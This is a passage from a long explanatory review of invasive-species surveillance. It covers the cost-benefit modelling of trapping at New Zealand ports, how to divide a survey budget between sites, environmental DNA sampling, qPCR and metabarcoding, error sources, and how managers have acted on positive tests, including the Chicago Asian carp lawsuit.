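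The plan with the lowest expected total cost used about 10,000 traps a year. The trapping would cost $54 million over the 30 years, in 2011 US dollars and with future spending discounted at 5% a year. It would reduce the expected total cost of trapping, eradication and damage from $776 million to $476 million, a saving of $300 million, or 39%. A thousand traps, divided well between the ports, would save $227 million.

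The researchers changed their assumptions one at a time, and trapping was worth its cost in every case. The best number of traps was always above 1,000, but it varied a good deal, most of all with the discount rate. A government that gives more weight to costs decades away should set many more traps today.

The $300 million is an average over rare disasters. In the model, 0.065 new species arrive each year, or about two in 30 years, and roughly one species in ten does severe damage to city trees or plantations. In most 30-year periods no severely damaging species would arrive, so the traps would appear to have been a waste of money, and a finance ministry that judged the programme by its catches would probably close it.

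The estimated returns on small budgets also look suspiciously high. Fifty traps, costing less than $50,000 a year, had an expected net benefit of $69 million. That estimate depends partly on the model's assumption that, without traps, general surveillance misses every population for a fixed number of years and then always finds it. If gardeners and foresters would find some populations earlier, the traps would add less. *Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests* reports that, in the researchers' sensitivity analysis, official surveillance was worth more where other people were unlikely to find the pest.

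A more recent model of the same four ports shows how much the results depend on such assumptions. *Optimal allocation of resources among general and species-specific tools* (Nguyen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compares general traps, whose lures attract many kinds of beetle, with specialised traps for a few species. It keeps the earlier model's arrival rate and trap prices, but its best programme of general traps alone has about 113,000 traps, eleven times the earlier number. In Tauranga, that is 700 traps per square kilometre, or one about every 38 metres.

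The number is higher mainly because doing nothing costs about $8.2 billion in their model, compared with $776 million in the earlier one. They assumed that 10% of species are highly damaging to forests, up from 5% in the earlier model. They also assumed that nobody would eradicate a species unless a trap had caught it, which in effect set the background detection rate to zero. This second assumption fits poorly with the New Zealand records, in which the public finds a large share of new plant pests. The 113,000 is therefore better treated as an upper bound than as a number to plan for.

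Comparing the two kinds of trap is more useful, because both face the same assumptions. General traps alone reduced total expected costs to between 11% and 26% of the cost of doing nothing, depending on the port. Specialised traps alone reduced them only to between 63% and 68%, even though each had an 80% sensitivity to its target species, against 15% for a general trap. A highly sensitive trap doesn't help with species it cannot catch, and most of the forest pests that reached Australia were not on any list of species to look for.

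Adding specialised traps to general ones saved only a little more, unless the general traps missed some species entirely. When Nguyen and colleagues assumed that general traps could not catch the 5% of species with a specialised lure, all of them highly damaging, the cost of using only general traps more than quadrupled in Tauranga. With both kinds of trap in place, the same assumption raised costs by only 4% to 7%.

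Simpler estimates can at least set a ceiling on spending. *A Coordinated, Risk-Based, National Forest Biosecurity Surveillance Program for Australian Forests* (Carnegie, Tovar and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation that keeping one pest, the pine wilt nematode, out of Queensland would be worth up to AU$345,000 a year. That sum has to cover every measure against the nematode, including border inspection, so the share for surveys would be smaller.

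### When to search hardest

Both New Zealand models keep the number of traps the same every year. Holden and colleagues dropped that restriction in *The economic benefit of time-varying surveillance effort for invasive species management* (2016). They used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole schedule at once, to minimise the combined cost of sampling, eradication and damage.

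For a species that is already present and seldom arrives again from outside, the best schedule often starts with intense searching and then tapers off. The recommended schedule has three phases: intense surveillance until managers have found most of the hidden populations, medium effort until they have cleared most of the heavily infested places, and low effort indefinitely after that. This captures most of the benefit of adjusting effort continuously. Where new infestations keep arriving independently from elsewhere, constant effort is cost-effective.

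A port where ships arrive every week is the second kind of place, which supports the constant trapping in the New Zealand models. A national park with a recently discovered weed is closer to the first. The result also helps to explain why some earlier studies concluded that managers overspend on finding new populations. Those studies allowed only constant effort, so they could not show the value of searching intensely at the start.

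### Dividing a budget between places

Managers have usually searched where the species is most likely to be. In *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, Hauser and McCarthy (2009) argue that sites also differ in what could be lost, how easily searchers can find the invader and how easily they can remove it. They use a model to calculate how much to search each site to minimise the expected cost of management.

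The site most likely to contain an invader does not always warrant the most search money. Suppose a site has a 10% chance of containing an invader, and missing it would cost an extra $100,000. The expected loss without any search is $10,000. If searchers cover the ground at random, each additional $1,000 of searching cuts the remaining chance of missing the invader by the same fraction. The best amount to spend then depends on how easy the invader is to find.

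| Chance that the first $1,000 finds the invader if it is there | Best amount to spend | Sensitivity achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | nothing | 0% |
| 26% | $3,700 | 67% |
| 63% | $2,300 | 90% |
| 95% | $1,100 | 97% |

The best amount to spend on search is highest for invaders that are moderately hard to find. A little search is enough for those that are easy to find. If an invader is almost impossible to find, the first $1,000 of search prevents less than $500 of expected loss, so the money is better spent elsewhere or on a better method. Doubling the arrival risk less than doubles the best amount. In the third row, raising the chance of presence from 10% to 20% raises the best amount only from $2,300 to $3,000.

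Damage per unit of area also matters. In the New Zealand model of Epanchin-Niell and colleagues, Tauranga's expected annual damage was half of Auckland's, but its urban area was much smaller (168 km² against 1,086 km²). Each trap in Tauranga therefore protected more, and the best plan placed traps most densely there, although Auckland had more traps in total. An earlier paper modelling a single invader, *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* (Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues, 2012), similarly concluded that allowing for differences in arrival rates and sampling costs between places can greatly reduce the total cost.

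Sampling costs differ partly because surveyors spend much of their time travelling. In the baseline survey that Stutts and colleagues costed, running 448 traps for 60 days cost $18,087, including $12,711 for servicing them. Blackburn and Epanchin-Niell found that the cost per survey point falls as the points get closer together and also depends on the road network. This favours concentrating samples in fewer places, as long as the samples remain independent.

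The practical way to allocate a fixed budget is in small portions. The planner gives the first portion to whichever combination of site and pest would yield the largest expected saving, recalculates, and repeats until the money is gone. Each extra portion at a site usually achieves less than the one before, so the planner ends up spreading the money over several sites, to the point where moving a dollar from one site to another would not help.

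A tool built for the US Department of Agriculture in 2019 works this way. *Bioeconomic modeling for decision-support* (Epanchin-Niell 2020) describes the tool and tests it on three invented pests and four invented sites. The tool assumes that the public has a chance of finding a pest each year, which grows with the infested area, rather than that everybody notices it after a fixed number of years. Two of the sites had the same high damage and the same high arrival rate, but the public's yearly chance of noticing a pest that covered a square kilometre was 5% to 10% at one and 40% to 50% at the other. The site with the lower chance received the three largest shares of the budget, one for each pest. Dividing the money equally among all the sites and pests produced much lower net benefits.

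The invented example agrees with the circular-spread illustration, but in practice the sites where nobody would notice a pest are often remote, and remote places usually receive less cargo and fewer arrivals. A planner has to weigh the low background detection rate against the low arrival rate, and estimates of both are poor. The American tool therefore takes a range for every quantity and repeats the calculation with random draws from those ranges. A cautious planner can then choose the allocation that does best in the draws where surveys would prevent the greatest losses.

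Where a disease is already present, the rule may be simpler. Horie, Haight and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal strategies for the surveillance and control of forest pathogens*, modelled surveying for oak wilt, a fungal disease, and then treating it. They estimated that a budget of $1 million would save 185 trees, at about $5,400 each. The best rule of thumb was to start with the sites with the highest proportion of infected trees.

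All these allocations assume that somebody will act on a find. Epanchin-Niell notes that a survey has little economic value if its result would not change what people do, except where a trading partner demands proof that an area is free of a pest. A site should therefore rank low if no treatment exists and nobody could use the warning to prepare, even if it has a high arrival risk and a sensitive trap.

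## Sampling and testing for environmental DNA

Every calculation of how much to search depends on the sensitivity of a single sample. For environmental DNA, this is hard to estimate because detection can fail at several points. The animal may shed very little DNA, the surveyor may fill the bottle in the wrong part of the lake, or the test may miss the species' DNA even when it is in the bottle.

### Bullfrogs in France and carp near Chicago

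Scientists looked for bacterial DNA in marine sediments as early as the 1980s. The search for invasive animals began when Ficetola, Miaud and colleagues (2008), in *Species detection using environmental DNA from water samples*, tested water for the American bullfrog. They chose it because earlier surveys of more than 2,500 French wetlands had shown where it lived. They first kept 1, 5 or 10 tadpoles in aquariums holding three litres of water. After 24 hours, 15 ml of water was enough to detect the species in all 18 aquariums with tadpoles, and none of the six without tadpoles tested positive.

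They then took three 15 ml samples from each of nine ponds and tested each pond's water 9 to 15 times. Three ponds had many bullfrogs, three had only one or two known adults, and three had none. The tests detected bullfrog DNA in all six ponds with bullfrogs and in none of the other three. On average, 79% of the tests were positive in the ponds with many bullfrogs and 37% in the ponds with few.

The researchers used the 37% to calculate that nine tests would all miss a sparse population about 1.5% of the time. This is optimistic, because only two of the nine tests were positive in two of the three sparse ponds, and at that rate all nine would miss the population about 10% of the time. The nine tests also shared three water samples, so they were not independent.

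The method's first large trial was a search for silver and bighead carp, two Asian fish that had spread through the Mississippi basin. By 2009 they were close to Lake Michigan, and agencies wanted to know how close. *Fisheries CSI* (Peoples 2013) summarises a comparison that the biologist Chris Jerde and three others published in 2011. Agencies spent 62 days electrofishing (stunning fish with an electric current so that crews can collect them), while Jerde's team collected water samples. The water sampling produced considerably more detections per person-hour. It also found carp DNA beyond the electric barriers meant to stop the fish, where electrofishing had found no carp. However, the comparison counts a water sample containing carp DNA and a captured fish as equal detections, although only the captured fish proves that a carp was there.

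Jerde told Undark that when the team started, "there was literally one paper" to go on, which was about small ponds in France (*Even with DNA Detection, Asian Carp Continue to Evade Scientists*, 2020). He estimated that researchers had collected 30,000 samples around Chicago by 2020.

The early carp test was less sensitive than its users probably realised. *Improved Methods for Capture, Extraction, and Quantitative Assay of Environmental DNA*, from 2014, describes a trial in an experimental pond that held six carp. The standard procedure gave no positives. A new procedure, with a different filter, extraction method and test, had a detection probability of 95.8%. If the standard procedure performed similarly in the first Chicago surveys, their negative results were weak evidence that carp were absent.

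### How DNA enters the water and disappears

Fish shed DNA in mucus, scales and faeces, and release more in eggs and milt when they spawn. The amount varies between species. Dougherty, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring a keystone species (Alosa pseudoharengus) with environmental effects*, note that animals with exoskeletons lack the skin cells that produce mucus, so they may release less DNA. They can still be detected. *Targeted eDNA Survey Enables Consistent Detection of the Invasive Blue Crab* (2026) describes a successful test for this crustacean in the Adriatic.

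Water then dilutes the DNA and carries it away. *Guidance for environmental DNA sampling design and effort* cites a study of a Japanese bay in which DNA concentrations reflected the mass of mackerel within 10 to 150 metres of the sampling point. In a stream, the current brings DNA to the surveyor from further away. *Understanding environmental DNA detection probabilities* combines measurements of how much DNA brook trout shed with how long it persists downstream. Its model gives an 18% chance of detection at a density of one fish per kilometre of stream.

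Microbes, heat, acidity and ultraviolet light break DNA down. Jerde and colleagues report that it can last 10 to 58 days in cold, alkaline water with little ultraviolet light, but perhaps less than two days in natural waters. *Comparing the effectiveness of environmental DNA and camera traps* (Di Girolamo, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) cites a maximum of 25 days, with detection falling significantly by day 7. A positive test therefore usually means the DNA entered the water recently, although DNA bound to particles may last longer. Because DNA decays quickly, a surveyor can easily arrive too late to detect an animal that was passing through.

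### Collecting the samples

Jerde and colleagues recommend concentrating the search for a rare species on its preferred habitat, since the first few arrivals can take the best places. Carp surveyors sampled rivers near likely entry points, just below dams that block fish from moving upstream. Spring floods are a good time to look for carp, because the fish move upstream and spawn then, and the cool, cloudy water preserves their DNA. Such a narrow search can miss the species if surveyors are wrong about where it would go.

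There is no standard volume of water to sample. Ficetola and colleagues spun 15 ml in a centrifuge, and the first carp surveys filtered two litres through pores averaging 1.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). A survey for white sharks filtered half a litre through 0.22-micron pores. Fine pores catch smaller particles but clog sooner, so in murky water a coarser filter may collect more DNA by letting more water through. *How, what, and where you sample environmental DNA affects diversity estimates* (2024) compares one-litre samples with nets that strain 3,500 to 7,000 litres. DNA is spread unevenly through water, so several bottles from different places usually work better than one large bottle from one place.

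The survey by Dougherty and colleagues of alewives, small fish that are invasive in the Great Lakes region, shows how field sampling works. Before sampling each lake, the team sprayed the boat with bleach and let it dry. When they visited more than one lake in a day, they started with the one that had the fewest alewives, to reduce the risk of carrying DNA to the next. They filled ten 355 ml bottles per lake, five near the shore and five over the main basin, and put them on ice. Within eight hours they had filtered the water, placed the filters in a preserving solution and frozen them.

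At the laboratory, technicians break open the cells on the filter and separate out the DNA. They may also have to remove inhibitors, substances from soil, leaves or algae that interfere with the test.

### Testing for one species

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. A laboratory first designs two primers, short pieces of synthetic DNA that match the two ends of the stretch. In the common form of quantitative PCR (qPCR), it also designs a probe that matches part of the middle and carries a dye. The dye glows only when the copying process breaks the probe apart. The test then runs as follows:

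1. A technician mixes a few microlitres of the extracted DNA with the primers, the probe, the building blocks of DNA and a copying enzyme.
2. A machine heats the mixture to about 95 °C, which separates the two strands of each DNA molecule.
3. The machine cools the mixture to about 60 °C, and the primers and probe attach to any strands that match them.
4. The enzyme extends each primer into a new copy, breaking the probe on the way and releasing the glow.
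5. The machine repeats the heating and cooling up to about 50 times and measures the glow in each cycle.

Each cycle at most doubles the number of copies. At that rate, a sample that starts with ten times as much target DNA reaches a given brightness about 3.3 cycles earlier. The laboratory can estimate how many copies a sample started with by comparing it with known quantities of DNA. The older PCR that Ficetola and colleagues used showed only at the end whether any copying had taken place.

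The primers must match the target species' DNA and no other DNA that might be in the water. Di Girolamo and colleagues, who built a test for American mink, first compared their design with published DNA sequences. They then tried the test on tissue from river otters, badgers and two species of weasel, and it copied only mink DNA.

Each reaction uses only a small part of the extract. If the extract contains a handful of target copies, some reactions will receive none, so laboratories run several replicates of each sample. Droplet digital PCR divides the reaction into thousands of droplets and counts those that glow. The *Resource Manager's eDNA Toolbox*, a US Geological Survey guide, describes the method as highly sensitive and precise but usually more expensive than qPCR.

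### Reading many species at once

Metabarcoding uses primers that match a large group of species, such as fish. The DNA between the primers differs from species to species. A sequencing machine reads up to millions of copies of this DNA, and software compares each sequence, or "read", with a reference database. A single sample can reveal hundreds of species.

Software can assign DNA to the wrong species. Pappalardo, Pagenkopp Lohan and colleagues, in *What's in a name*, describe a sample of ships' ballast water from the north-east Pacific in which software assigned six reads to *Homo heidelbergensis*, a human species that died out about 200,000 years ago. The reads much more likely came from modern humans. This error was easy to spot because the species is extinct, but a false match to a plausible foreign crab would be harder to recognise.

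Reference databases are especially patchy for marine invertebrates, which include many invaders. If an invader has no entry, the software may leave it unnamed or give it the name of a relative. Read counts can also mislead, because they rise with the total number of reads. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that a signal too faint to appear among 100,000 reads may reach several hundred if the machine produces 50 million. Read counts from slight contamination rise in the same way. The researchers put more trust in a species that appears in several independent reactions or samples than in one with many reads in a single reaction.

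Metabarcoding is often thought to be less sensitive than qPCR, but direct comparisons disagree:

- In *Improving an endangered marine species distribution* (2025), qPCR was more sensitive for Atlantic wolffish. In one set of samples, 33% of the detections came from qPCR alone.
- In *Comparison of qPCR and metabarcoding for environmental DNA surveillance* (2024), qPCR found a fish parasite at 15 of 38 stream sites and metabarcoding found it at 14.
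- In *Dive surveys and eDNA detect contrasting macroalgal community composition in Nova Scotia* (2026), qPCR was positive for four target seaweeds in 67.4% of samples and metabarcoding in 76.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Part of qPCR's advantage in the wolffish study may come from the larger number of replicates that laboratories usually run with it.

qPCR is the better test when surveyors are looking for a particular species, especially if a positive result could lead to an expensive response. Metabarcoding is better for ports and other places where the next arrival could be almost any species.

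Metabarcoding is also cheaper when there are many targets, because each additional species needs no additional test. *Metabarcoding is (usually) more cost effective than seining or qPCR* reaches the conclusion in its title for tidewater gobies and other estuarine fishes. Surveyors can also combine metabarcoding with qPCR. Deiner, Maechler and Hemple (2026), in *Utilizing environmental DNA analysis for monitoring invasive species from lakes and rivers*, use qPCR for quagga mussels and metabarcoding for the rest of the community.

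### Sensitivity at three levels

*Making eDNA more digestible* (Bolland, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) divides eDNA detection into three probabilities. Po is the probability that the species occupies the site. Ps is the probability that a water sample from an occupied site contains its DNA. Pr is the probability that one PCR replicate detects the DNA if the sample contains it.

In one example, a laboratory tests three samples, with three replicates of each. The first sample is positive in two replicates. The second contains no target DNA, although the species is at the site. The third contains the DNA, but all three replicates miss it. The second and third samples therefore both give three negatives, although another replicate might detect the DNA only in the third.

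An occupancy model estimates the three probabilities from the pattern of results across many sites. At an occupied site, the chance that a sample's first two replicates are positive and the third negative is Ps × Pr² × (1 − Pr). The chance that all three are negative is (1 − Ps) + Ps × (1 − Pr)³, because either the sample had no DNA or every replicate missed it. At a site with no positives, the model also allows for the species being absent. Software then finds the values of Po, Ps and Pr that make the results from all the sites most likely.

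Roughly, agreement between replicates of the same bottle determines Pr, and agreement between bottles from the same site determines Ps. If the laboratory runs only one replicate per bottle, the model cannot estimate Ps and Pr separately.

Griffiths (2023) gives values of 38.7%, 86.8% and 25.7% for European eels, apparently for Po, Ps and Pr in that order. If Pr is 25.7%, three replicates have a 59% chance of detecting DNA that is in the sample. Multiplying by Ps gives a 51% chance of detection per sample, so three samples have a sensitivity of 88%. The table compares this with a species whose DNA gets into only 30% of samples.

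| Survey of an occupied site | Sensitivity if Ps is 86.8% | Sensitivity if Ps is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 samples, 3 replicates each | 88% | 44% |
| 3 samples, 6 replicates each | 98% | 58% |
| 6 samples, 3 replicates each | 99% | 69% |

For the eels, running more replicates is nearly as good as collecting more water, and usually cheaper. For the other species, there is a 34% chance that none of the three bottles contains the DNA, so more laboratory work on them cannot raise the sensitivity above 66%.

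If 38.7% of sites have eels, a site where all nine tests are negative still has about a 7% chance of having them. With six samples, the chance falls below 1%. Griffiths concluded with more than 99% certainty that 27 sites had no eels. *Proving a negative* (2025) develops this approach into a way to design surveys that provide the confidence a decision requires.

These values apply to established populations. A few newly arrived fish would shed less DNA, so a planner who uses Ps from a well-populated lake will overestimate the survey's sensitivity. Estimates from small surveys are also unreliable. Dougherty and colleagues fitted a model to seven alewife lakes, and its predicted detection rates were almost unrelated to the observed rates.

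### Causes of error and how to expose them

The table lists the main ways in which a test can go wrong.

| Cause | Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty boat, bottle or gloves | False positive | Field blank: clean water that surveyors take to the site and treat as a sample |
| Dirty filtering equipment | False positive | Filter blank: clean water passed through a filter |
| Contamination during extraction | False positive | Extraction blank, with no sample in it |
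| Contamination of the PCR mixture | False positive | A reaction with no DNA added |
| Primers that copy a related species | False positive | Trials on relatives' tissue; sequencing the copies |
| Wrong or missing database entry | Either | A second database or a second gene |
| DNA that arrived without the animal | Misleading positive | No laboratory control; repeated sampling in and around the site |
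| No target DNA in the bottle | False negative | More bottles, taken at other places and times |
| Inhibitors in the water | False negative | Known DNA added to the reaction |
| Primers that fit the local population poorly | False negative | Trials on tissue from that population |
| Failed chemicals or equipment | False negative | A positive control, which should always react |

A clean blank is weak evidence against sporadic contamination. If contamination affects one sample in a hundred at random, a single blank has a 1% chance of revealing it, and 50 blanks would miss it 61% of the time. Blanks are much better at exposing a contaminated batch of chemicals, which affects every sample and blank. The standard carp procedure that failed in the 2014 pond trial did not include extraction blanks.

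Inhibitors produce a result that looks like an ordinary negative. To detect them, Di Girolamo and colleagues added a known piece of DNA to their reactions, with a probe of a different colour. If that DNA fails to react on time, something in the water is blocking the test, and a negative result does not show that the species is absent.

No laboratory control can show how real DNA reached the site. Carp DNA can travel in slime on barges or in the droppings of birds that have eaten carp, and *Persistence of DNA in Carcasses, Slime and Avian Feces* (2014) examines how long such material might mislead surveyors. Undark reports that street runoff from a pumping station near Chicago's Chinatown, where people buy and eat the fish, is another possible source. Metabarcoding has the same problem. An earlier study listed sardines and another marine fish as present in Californian estuaries, but their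 DNA had probably come from elsewhere. Testing for RNA, which decays within hours or days, might one day show that the source was recently alive.

Laboratories also have to decide how many positive replicates to require. Suppose each replicate has a 1% false positive rate and, as with the eels, a 25.7% chance of detecting DNA that is present. Counting a sample as positive if at least one of three replicates is positive gives a 59% chance of detecting the DNA and a 3% false positive rate. Requiring two positives lowers the false positive rate to 0.03% but also lowers the chance of detection to 16%. A sensible compromise is to run more replicates after a single positive.

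Some tests have low rates of both false positives and false negatives. Nichols, Fraiola and colleagues built a test for a red alga that smothers Hawaiian reefs, described in *Navigating uncertainty in environmental DNA detection of a nuisance marine macroalga*. They estimated a false positive rate of at most 3% and a false negative rate of at most 11%. At shallow sites, the test detected the alga even where it covered less than 1% of the seabed.

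A usable report gives the number of samples and replicates, how many were positive, the volume of water, the control results and, for metabarcoding, the total number of reads. Jerde and colleagues warn that most searches for rare species return only negative results, which managers and the public easily misread as proof of absence. Writing "none of ten samples was positive" is therefore safer than writing "absent".

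### Comparisons with nets, cameras and electrofishing

The results so far don't support a general claim that eDNA is more sensitive than other methods. Dougherty and colleagues used eDNA to test seven lakes that contained alewives, and missed the fish in three of them. A purse seine, a net that encircles 100 m² of water, caught alewives in all seven. Those three lakes had about 0.02 to 0.12 alewives per square metre. If those densities held across each lake, the eDNA tests missed populations of roughly 40,000 to 100,000 fish. This is a poor result for a method meant to find the first few arrivals, though the small sample bottles may partly explain it.

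A third method, measuring zooplankton, did as well as the net. Alewives eat the largest zooplankton, so a short average length among those that remain indicates that the fish are present. Using a cut-off of 0.415 mm, the researchers correctly classified all 30 lakes in that part of the study. Both methods' perfect scores somewhat overstate their accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 30 lakes and reclassified two lakes as free of alewives after neither the plankton nor the nets showed any sign of the fish.

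Di Girolamo and colleagues found no significant difference between eDNA and cameras in detecting mink in Indiana. Over 21 weekly surveys at seven sites, cameras detected mink in seven surveys and at four sites, while water samples detected them in five surveys and at five sites. The estimated detection probabilities were 0.36 for cameras, 0.25 for eDNA and 0.47 for both together. They also cite a broader survey in which eDNA detected 14% more mammal species than cameras did overall, but cameras alone recorded nine of the 12 carnivores.

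eDNA has done better in other places. According to USGS's *Battling Invaders*, agency staff consider it far more effective than visual searches for Burmese pythons in the Everglades. *Active eDNA is more cost effective than fyke nets or passive eDNA* reports that filtered water samples had an advantage over nets in tracking the pearl cichlid, an invasive fish in an Australian river.

There is also evidence that positive tests reflect real fish. In *Validation of eDNA surveillance sensitivity for detection of Asian carps*, Mahon, Jerde and colleagues (2013) sampled a stretch of canal before managers poisoned it. The species with the highest proportion of positive samples also had the most carcasses afterwards. In Lake Erie, Bopp et al. (2024) compared water tests with signals from acoustically tagged grass carp. In 65% of the weeks with positive tests, receivers had detected at least one tagged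 carp one to six days earlier. Untagged fish could account for some of the positive tests in the remaining weeks.

Whether eDNA is cheaper depends heavily on the method it is compared with. Evans, Shirey and colleagues, in *Comparative Cost and Effort of Fish Distribution Detection*, found that eDNA cost 67% less than electrofishing each stretch of a Wisconsin stream three times. It cost more than electrofishing only to check whether brook trout were present, which is the fairer comparison for early detection. For mink, eDNA cost twice as much as cameras but took 58% as much time.

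At Dougherty and colleagues' prices, mostly from July 2022, supplies and laboratory fees come to about $43 per water sample, of which about $40 is for the laboratory. Excluding reusable equipment, testing a lake for eDNA with ten samples and labour at $15 an hour cost about $535, compared with $140 for netting and about $25 for plankton sampling. At those prices, labour would have to cost more than $170 an hour before eDNA became cheaper than netting.

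Surveys of whole communities can cost much more. *eDNA surveys substantially expand known geographic and ecological niche boundaries* (2025) puts the cost of analysing ten marine samples at about €5,000, or €500 each, excluding travel. Basic supplies cost far less. Fu et al. (2021) reported average prices of $7.96 for a bottle, $1.51 for a filter and $3.54 for extraction materials. Costs will therefore fall mainly if laboratories can process samples more cheaply or if surveyors can do without them.

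### On land, in the air and without a laboratory

Testing water for a single species' DNA is routine. Cook (2025) lists British examples, including tests for great crested newts in licensing and for crayfish and crayfish plague, but describes tests of whole communities as emerging. American agencies routinely test for carp, and Deiner and colleagues' company monitors quagga mussels for the Swiss cantons of Zurich and Aargau.

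Land animals are harder to survey because their DNA doesn't collect in lakes or streams unless they enter the water, as mink and pythons do. Soil and sediment hold DNA, but a small scoop represents only the ground around it. Dema, Crichton and colleagues are developing inexpensive equipment that community groups could use to sample sediment (*Accessible and cost-effective deployment of environmental DNA (eDNA) samplers for sediment*, 2026).

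Air sampling is mostly at the trial stage. USGS placed air samplers in shipping containers and used metabarcoding to look for insects, including mosquitoes. This proof of concept showed that detecting several species at once was feasible, but not how often the samplers would miss a single beetle. In Hawaii, another USGS project tests the air for the fungi that cause rapid ʻōhiʻa death, a disease of native trees.

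Automatic samplers are further along in development. USGS is installing robotic samplers at river-flow stations, and on underwater vehicles in the Great Lakes, to look for zebra and quagga mussels. A wider review, *Environmental DNA as a tool for hydropower impact assessments* (2025), describes automatic samplers and autonomous vehicles as still being developed and tested. These tools would make frequent sampling cheaper, which matters when DNA lasts only a few days, but each sample would still need a test.

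Portable tests could shorten the wait for results, which took three weeks after one round of sampling in Chicago in 2019. USGS has validated a portable kit for invasive carp, and other on-site tests need simpler equipment than PCR does. The US Department of Agriculture is developing a rapid test for invasive rats on Pacific islands. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of eDNA Technology for Invasive Species Detection* (Baumgartner, Eshaghi and colleagues, 2025), a student report for the department, estimates that the test would save island authorities time and money.

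## Deciding what a positive DNA test justifies

A positive test shows that the sample contained DNA matching the target species. It can't show whether a living animal shed that DNA, whether the animal was near where the sample was taken, or whether there are enough animals to breed. Part of the doubt arises because new arrivals are rare. If a site has a 1% prior chance of having the species, one positive from even a good test raises that chance to only about 48%. The rest comes from the many ways a species' DNA can reach a place where the species does not live.

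### Ruling out other sources

| Possible source of the DNA | Follow-up that helps to expose it |
|---|---|
| Ballast water, or slime on a hull | Sample again after the ship has left |
| Discarded bait or a carcass | Sample again a month or more later |
| Droppings of birds that fed elsewhere | Take many samples across the site and see whether the same spots stay positive |
| Sewage or street runoff | Sample above and below each outfall |
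| A population upstream | Sample upstream until the signal stops |
| Old DNA in disturbed sediment | Test for RNA, which decays sooner |
| Contamination | Collect new samples with clean equipment and send some to a second laboratory |
| A related species | Test a second genetic marker (another stretch of DNA) and sequence the copies |

Repeat sampling rules out the most explanations for the least money. DNA from a single carcass usually lasts days or weeks, so positives two months apart suggest a continuing source. But a sewer carrying fish-market waste also releases fish DNA every day, so surveyors have to vary the place as well as the date. In rivers, the sampling sites may have to be far apart, since Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that DNA travels from a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres downstream.

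A second marker and sequencing check only whether the laboratory has identified the right species. They can't rule out sewage or bait as the source, because carp DNA from a restaurant drain has the same sequence as DNA from a live carp. But misidentification is common enough to justify the check. Pappalardo and colleagues looked up 352 non-native marine species in North America in a major reference database, and 26 had only one reference sequence for the standard marker, which is too few to show how much the species varies or how it differs from its relatives.

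*The risks of using molecular biodiversity data for incidental detection of species* (Darling, Pochon and colleagues, 2020) describes a near miss of this kind. In 2018 a doctoral student in New Zealand, who was developing methods for surveying marine life, recovered a single sequence that software assigned to a notifiable pathogen. The government was then controlling that pathogen in part of the South Island, presuming it was absent elsewhere, and the student's sample would have put it in the North Island. An adviser noticed the name and asked for more tests before publication, and these showed that the assignment was wrong. New Zealand law requires new organisms to be reported, so an unchecked name in a thesis could have set off an official response.

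The last follow-up is a search for the animal itself. Finding a specimen confirms that the species is present, but a failed search is much weaker evidence of absence than people tend to assume. Suppose the chance of presence after a positive test is 48%, and crews then search with nets that have a 10% sensitivity for a sparse population. If they catch nothing, the chance falls only to 45%. A search with 80% sensitivity would lower it to 16%, but if such a search were available, there would have been little reason to test for DNA first.

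### Why managers hesitate

Sepulveda, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Are Environmental DNA Methods Ready for Aquatic Invasive Species Management?*, asked whether the method or its users were holding eDNA back. They judged the method by the Daubert standard, which American federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Under this standard, courts consider whether a technique has been tested in real conditions, whether it has been published after peer review, whether its error rate is known or knowable, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. They concluded that eDNA meets all five criteria, and noted that an American court had admitted eDNA evidence in 2010.

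They say the problem lies in deciding how to act on a positive result. A manager with a positive test has uncertain evidence, little chance of catching the animal while it is rare, and a response that may be expensive and unpopular. Most managers wait for a specimen, and when the nets come up empty, they take that as a reason to do nothing. Scientists complain that managers are ignoring an early warning, while managers reply that scientists have given them a test without enough guidance on how to respond to a positive result.

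This assessment is a little too generous to the method. The researchers describe the existing standards as often specific to one species or site, and methods for estimating an error rate are of limited help to a manager whose lake has no estimate. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes users' doubts to the lack of standardised and validated methods. Still, managers do act on DNA alone where someone has set the rules beforehand. In England, a positive test for the great crested newt, a protected native species, can stop a developer from building on a wetland. The government's conservation agency approved the test in 2014, and since 2017 it has accepted results only from laboratories that take part in blind trials.

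The sums at stake also explain the caution. Surveyors detected larvae of invasive mussels in Montana in 2016, and by 2020 nobody had found another mussel there. Governments nevertheless moved more than $13 million into prevention and early detection in the region. By one estimate, established mussels would cause $234 million in damage a year in Montana, so even if the detection was a false alarm, the money equals only about three weeks of the damage it was meant to prevent. Nobody can tell from the empty samples since then whether the larvae died out, whether the measures helped or whether there was ever a population.

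### The carp dispute near Chicago

The largest legal fight over a positive DNA test began after surveys found Asian carp DNA beyond the electric barriers near Chicago, in waterways that lead to Lake Michigan. Michigan and four other states sued Chicago's water reclamation district and the Army Corps of Engineers, which operates locks on those waterways, seeking a court order to close the locks. Sepulveda and colleagues report that detections in unexpected places drew intense criticism from some of the people affected and led to several court cases, with repeated motions to close structures that shipping depends on.

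The states argued that the DNA showed carp at or past the barriers, and that waiting to find a fish might mean acting too late, because nobody could remove carp from the Great Lakes once they were breeding there. Their opponents argued that nobody had linked the DNA to live fish, since barges, birds or sewers could have brought it, and that closing the locks would certainly disrupt freight and could worsen flooding. In June 2010, a commercial fisherman caught a live bighead carp in Lake Calumet, on the lake side of the barriers.

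The trial court refused to order the closure, and in August 2011 the federal appeals court upheld the refusal. The appeals judges took the threat more seriously than the trial judge had, but they still refused because of the cost of closure and because government agencies were already making a large effort to stop the carp. The DNA evidence had passed the Daubert test and been admitted, but the outcome depended on the remedy the states requested.

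Later catches support part of each side's case. Crews caught a silver carp beyond the barriers in 2017 and another in 2022, bringing the total to three fish in twelve years. Live carp can get past, as the states feared, though nobody can link any of the three to the DNA found in 2009. But so small a catch, despite heavy netting and electrofishing, looks more like occasional strays than the growing population that would have justified closing the locks. The agencies have since settled on a more modest response: when a positive test meets their written protocol, they take more water samples and search intensively for fish.

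### Scoring the responses before there is a positive

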